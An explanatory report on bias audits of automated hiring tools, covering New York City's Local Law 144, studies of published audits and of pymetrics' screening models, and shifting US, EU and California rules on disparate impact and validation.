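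## Bias audits of hiring tools in practice

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. An employer therefore can't rely indefinitely on a test of an old model or an old set of applicants. Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

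The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under DCWP's narrow interpretation, a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score and an interviewer's rating equal weight.

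### What the auditor has to calculate

The auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate if the tool selects people, or from the share of each group scoring above the sample's median if it only scores them. There are 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their fourteen combinations. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which large US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government.

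An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. In DCWP's screening example, the ratio for Native American women is the only one of the 23 below 0.8. They make up 0.7% of applicants, so the auditor could omit that ratio.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In DCWP's "culture fit" example, the ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, and the employer would meet the audit requirement by publishing those figures. DCWP also doesn't require auditors to compare scores with job performance, though they could, because its list of calculations is a minimum. The employer must tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, but doesn't have to show that the tool measures them.

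Suppose the running example is about hiring, and Y is 1 if a person would do the job well. The median of f* over both groups is 0.618. In group 1, 38% of people score above it, compared with 62% of group 2, so the impact ratio for group 1 is 0.62. Half of each group scores above the median of Chzhen and Schreuder's f, so the ratio for f is 1.00. DCWP's 2022 draft compared average scores instead. Under that formula, the ratio would have been 0.75 for f* and 1.00 for f.

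The median can also be a poor guide to whom an employer selects. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have 16 of the top 20 scores. The published ratio is 1.00. An employer that interviews only the top 20 selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

Employers can share an audit based on pooled data. An employer that already uses the tool may rely on other employers' records if it gave the auditor its own, while one that has never used it can rely on other employers' records alone. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" from any other source, as long as the summary explains how the auditor obtained it.

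### What employers published

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. There is no central register, and the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

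This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Gerchick and colleagues report that an earlier search, by Wright and colleagues in 2024, found 13 distinct audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the company is ignoring the law or exempt from it.

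| Finding by Gerchick and colleagues | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's definition rules out | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% |
| Date of the tool's first use not identifiable, although the law requires it | 86% |

The first row can be consistent with the earlier search, in which 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one that did.

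Missing data could change many of these results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if everyone with an unknown race or sex belonged to the category in question. In DCWP's screening example, where 250 people are in no category, their method gives a range of 0.51 to 1.27 for Black applicants, whose reported ratio is 0.84. In the published audits, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme. When they instead assumed that the people with missing data had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

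About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated the tool's scores with a random number function, so the results did not reflect how the tool treats anyone. In another set of test data, every group had an identical selection rate.

Even audits based on historical data could be hard to connect to a particular employer. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because they used the same analyses. A job applicant reading one of these reports can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company she is applying to.

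Some companies nevertheless presented their audit results as if they certified the tool. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

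### Enforcement in New York

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by DCWP when they published in June 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller found DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, a compliance website.

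Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that DCWP also took little action unless it received a complaint, and reviewed audits inadequately. Their firm conducts these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. DCWP has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors, but it wouldn't add evidence about job performance, because the rules don't require any.

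### When an employer has to show that a test predicts performance

Local Law 144's ratio follows the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In the Guidelines, the ratio is only a first step. If a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group, the employer must either stop using it or validate it by showing that it is related to the job.

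An employer can validate a test with a criterion-related study, which checks whether workers' test scores are significantly correlated with a measure of their job performance. The employer can also show that the test consists of work the job involves, such as a typing test for a typist.

The Guidelines encourage every employer to use valid procedures, but under section 1B an employer does not have to conduct a validity study if the procedure has no adverse impact. If a tool passes the selection-rate test, the Guidelines therefore do not require the employer to show that its scores predict performance. The employer could keep using the tool without checking this, even if its decisions were equivalent to a coin toss, as f's are in the running example.

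A validity study would catch f, whose correlation with the outcome in the running example is zero, compared with 0.56 for f*. But validation is a weaker test than closeness to f*, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The rule that scores everyone either 0.51 or 0.49 has a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome, although it is nearly as far from f* as a constant score. In practice, the employer also has performance data only for the people it hired, and supervisors' ratings may be biased.

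Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, a worker who brings a disparate-impact claim has to show that a practice disproportionately excludes a group, but not that the employer intended this. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by pointing to an equally useful alternative that excludes fewer people.

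Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the test for any screening device under the act is whether it measures what the job requires. But in a disparate-impact case, a court takes up that question only after someone has shown a disparity. Capable applicants therefore have no disparate-impact case against a tool that rejects them at the same rate in every group.

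### The Guidelines in 2026

The federal government is now trying to withdraw this framework. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 called for an end to disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The EEOC then stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. It argued that the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of its likely intent. A selection-rate test can create this pressure because an employer can pass it by adjusting decisions until the rates match. But the Guidelines let an employer keep a tool with unequal rates if it validates the tool, so the pressure should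 be greatest on employers that can't afford a validity study or whose tools don't predict performance.

The DOJ opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* said that private plaintiffs can still sue and that the Guidelines were still part of the regulations.

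The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its rules on July 31, 2026. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, and the change has limited effect on private employers. By October, the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, Law360 reported. The Guidelines remain in the regulations until the commission completes the rescission.

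Rescission would remove the four-fifths threshold and the main federal instructions for validating a test. It would not repeal Title VII or Local Law 144, which has its own formula. But Local Law 144 covers the categories that employers are "required" to report on the EEO-1 form, which the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). If the requirement disappears, the city may have to write its own list.

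### One vendor and 1,746 positions

The best evidence on how a vendor's tools treat real applicants comes from pymetrics, which screens people with short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trains a model that turns a person's results into a score between 0 and 1. By default it recommends people who score above 0.5. It also tries to remove bias from each model before releasing it.

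In a 2021 pymetrics-funded study, Wilson and colleagues examined seven of these models, all of which the company had constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that the audit supported the company's claim. But an audit of this kind can't show how the models will affect real applicants. Researchers at pymetrics later published selection rates for deployed models and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines, but they had pooled all the applications.

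Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research. The pooled selection rates again passed the four-fifths rule, so the researchers tested each position separately.

A position counted as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race were tested, so the percentages below are shares of those positions, not of all 1,746.

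| | Asian | Black | Hispanic or Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact, before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact, after correction | 5.32% | 10.62% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

To correct for testing hundreds of positions, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. They note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, which can investigate a single employer.

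The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications that Black applicants submitted, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Asian applicants submitted 115,317 applications to the affected positions, or 14.74% of all their applications, and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each of these positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

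Pooling positions can hide such gaps because smaller or opposite gaps in other positions offset them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The tool recommends 40 Black and 60 white applicants for the first job, a ratio of 0.67, and 60 Black and 56 white applicants for the second. Across both jobs, it recommends 50% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.86. Grouping the real positions by occupation also hid nearly all of the adverse impact. The exception was architecture and engineering, where the ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

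The method could exaggerate some gaps because it compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate for that position. When few people apply, that rate may be high partly by luck. But Hispanic applicants, who were about as numerous as Black applicants, faced adverse impact in only 0.8% of positions after correction, so such luck probably explains little of the 10.62%.

Missing data is a bigger concern, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this led them to undercount adverse impact, since they missed affected applicants and had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported their race. However, the gaps among applicants who didn't report their race could be larger or smaller than among those who did.

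They mainly advise auditors and regulators to measure adverse impact for each position. US guidelines already treat discrimination job by job, but DCWP's worked example merges data from several employers, and the city's guidance doesn't address the difference. They also recommend that agencies monitor how many employers depend on the same vendor, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data.

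The second recommendation reflects a harm that group statistics don't measure. The same people can be rejected everywhere they apply even if an employer selects every group at the same rate. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, which is more than if the decisions had been independent. This is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so similar models keep producing the same result.

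### What the pymetrics scores predicted

These figures don't show whether pymetrics recommended the right people, because Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality and did not test whether the games predict performance. The way pymetrics trained its models is another reason for caution.

For each model, the positive examples were at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database. The model therefore learned to distinguish the client's employees from other people, not to directly predict who would do the job well. An employer could still take performance into account by choosing its best workers as the positive examples.

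To see what such a score measures, suppose the employer does choose its best workers, the two kinds of example are equally numerous, and the model learns the difference between them perfectly. Leaving aside any correction for bias, the score for features x satisfies

score ÷ (1 − score) = (how much likelier than average an employee with features x is to be a top worker) × (how common x is among employees ÷ how common x is in the database)

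The first factor depends on performance, and the second on whom the employer hired in the past. Suppose employees with certain features are twice as likely as average to be top workers, but these features are a quarter as common in the workforce as in the database. The product is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which gives a score of 1/3, so pymetrics would not recommend people with these features.

If an employer had rarely hired people of a particular race or sex because of past discrimination, a model that scores applicants by their resemblance to current staff would tend to repeat the pattern. A correction for bias could equalize selection rates between races or sexes, but the model would still measure resemblance to current staff rather than predict performance.

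### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires more evidence about accuracy than New York does. It classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and their providers to state the accuracy measures in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

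The Act doesn't set an impact ratio, and a provider has to decide what to measure accuracy against. A vendor that trained a model as pymetrics did might report how well the model separates employees from random profiles. That figure could be high even if the model could not predict job performance.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, and Bommasani and colleagues give the same date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest.

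California's Civil Rights Council adopted rules on automated hiring decisions that took effect in October 2025. A court or agency deciding a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its tool for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules don't prescribe a particular statistic, so an impact ratio is one piece of evidence, and an employer that ignored a bad result could be worse off than if it had never tested.

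### The case for selection-rate audits

To run a selection-rate audit, an employer needs only the number of applicants and the number of people selected in each category. For a validity study, it would need scores and performance ratings for about 190 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between them, and it would have to wait until those workers had been in the job long enough to rate.

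Regulators can also use the ratio to compare tools as different as a résumé screen, a video interview and a set of games, because it means the same thing for each. Job performance is harder to compare because employers define it differently. New York has lost much of the ratio's comparability by letting auditors pool employers, rely on invented data and use the median score as the cutoff, but a city could fix these problems without changing the formula.

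The most important defence of these audits is that they measure whom a tool excludes, not how well it predicts job performance. An audit that required performance data would miss everyone the tool rejected at the first screen. Bommasani and colleagues found that nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants were for positions with adverse impact, and they didn't need to know how well anyone would have worked. They note that evidence of adverse impact can be enough to begin an investigation, and that questions about validity can come later.

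This is a good argument for measuring selection rates, but a weaker one for waiving validity studies when the rates are equal. A tool with no predictive value excludes people for reasons unrelated to the job, even if it excludes the same share of every group. Regulators could require validity evidence regardless of the impact ratio. Many employers have fewer than 190 people in a role, so they would probably have to pool their performance data. The auditor would then need to check that the tool predicts performance within each job, not only on average.
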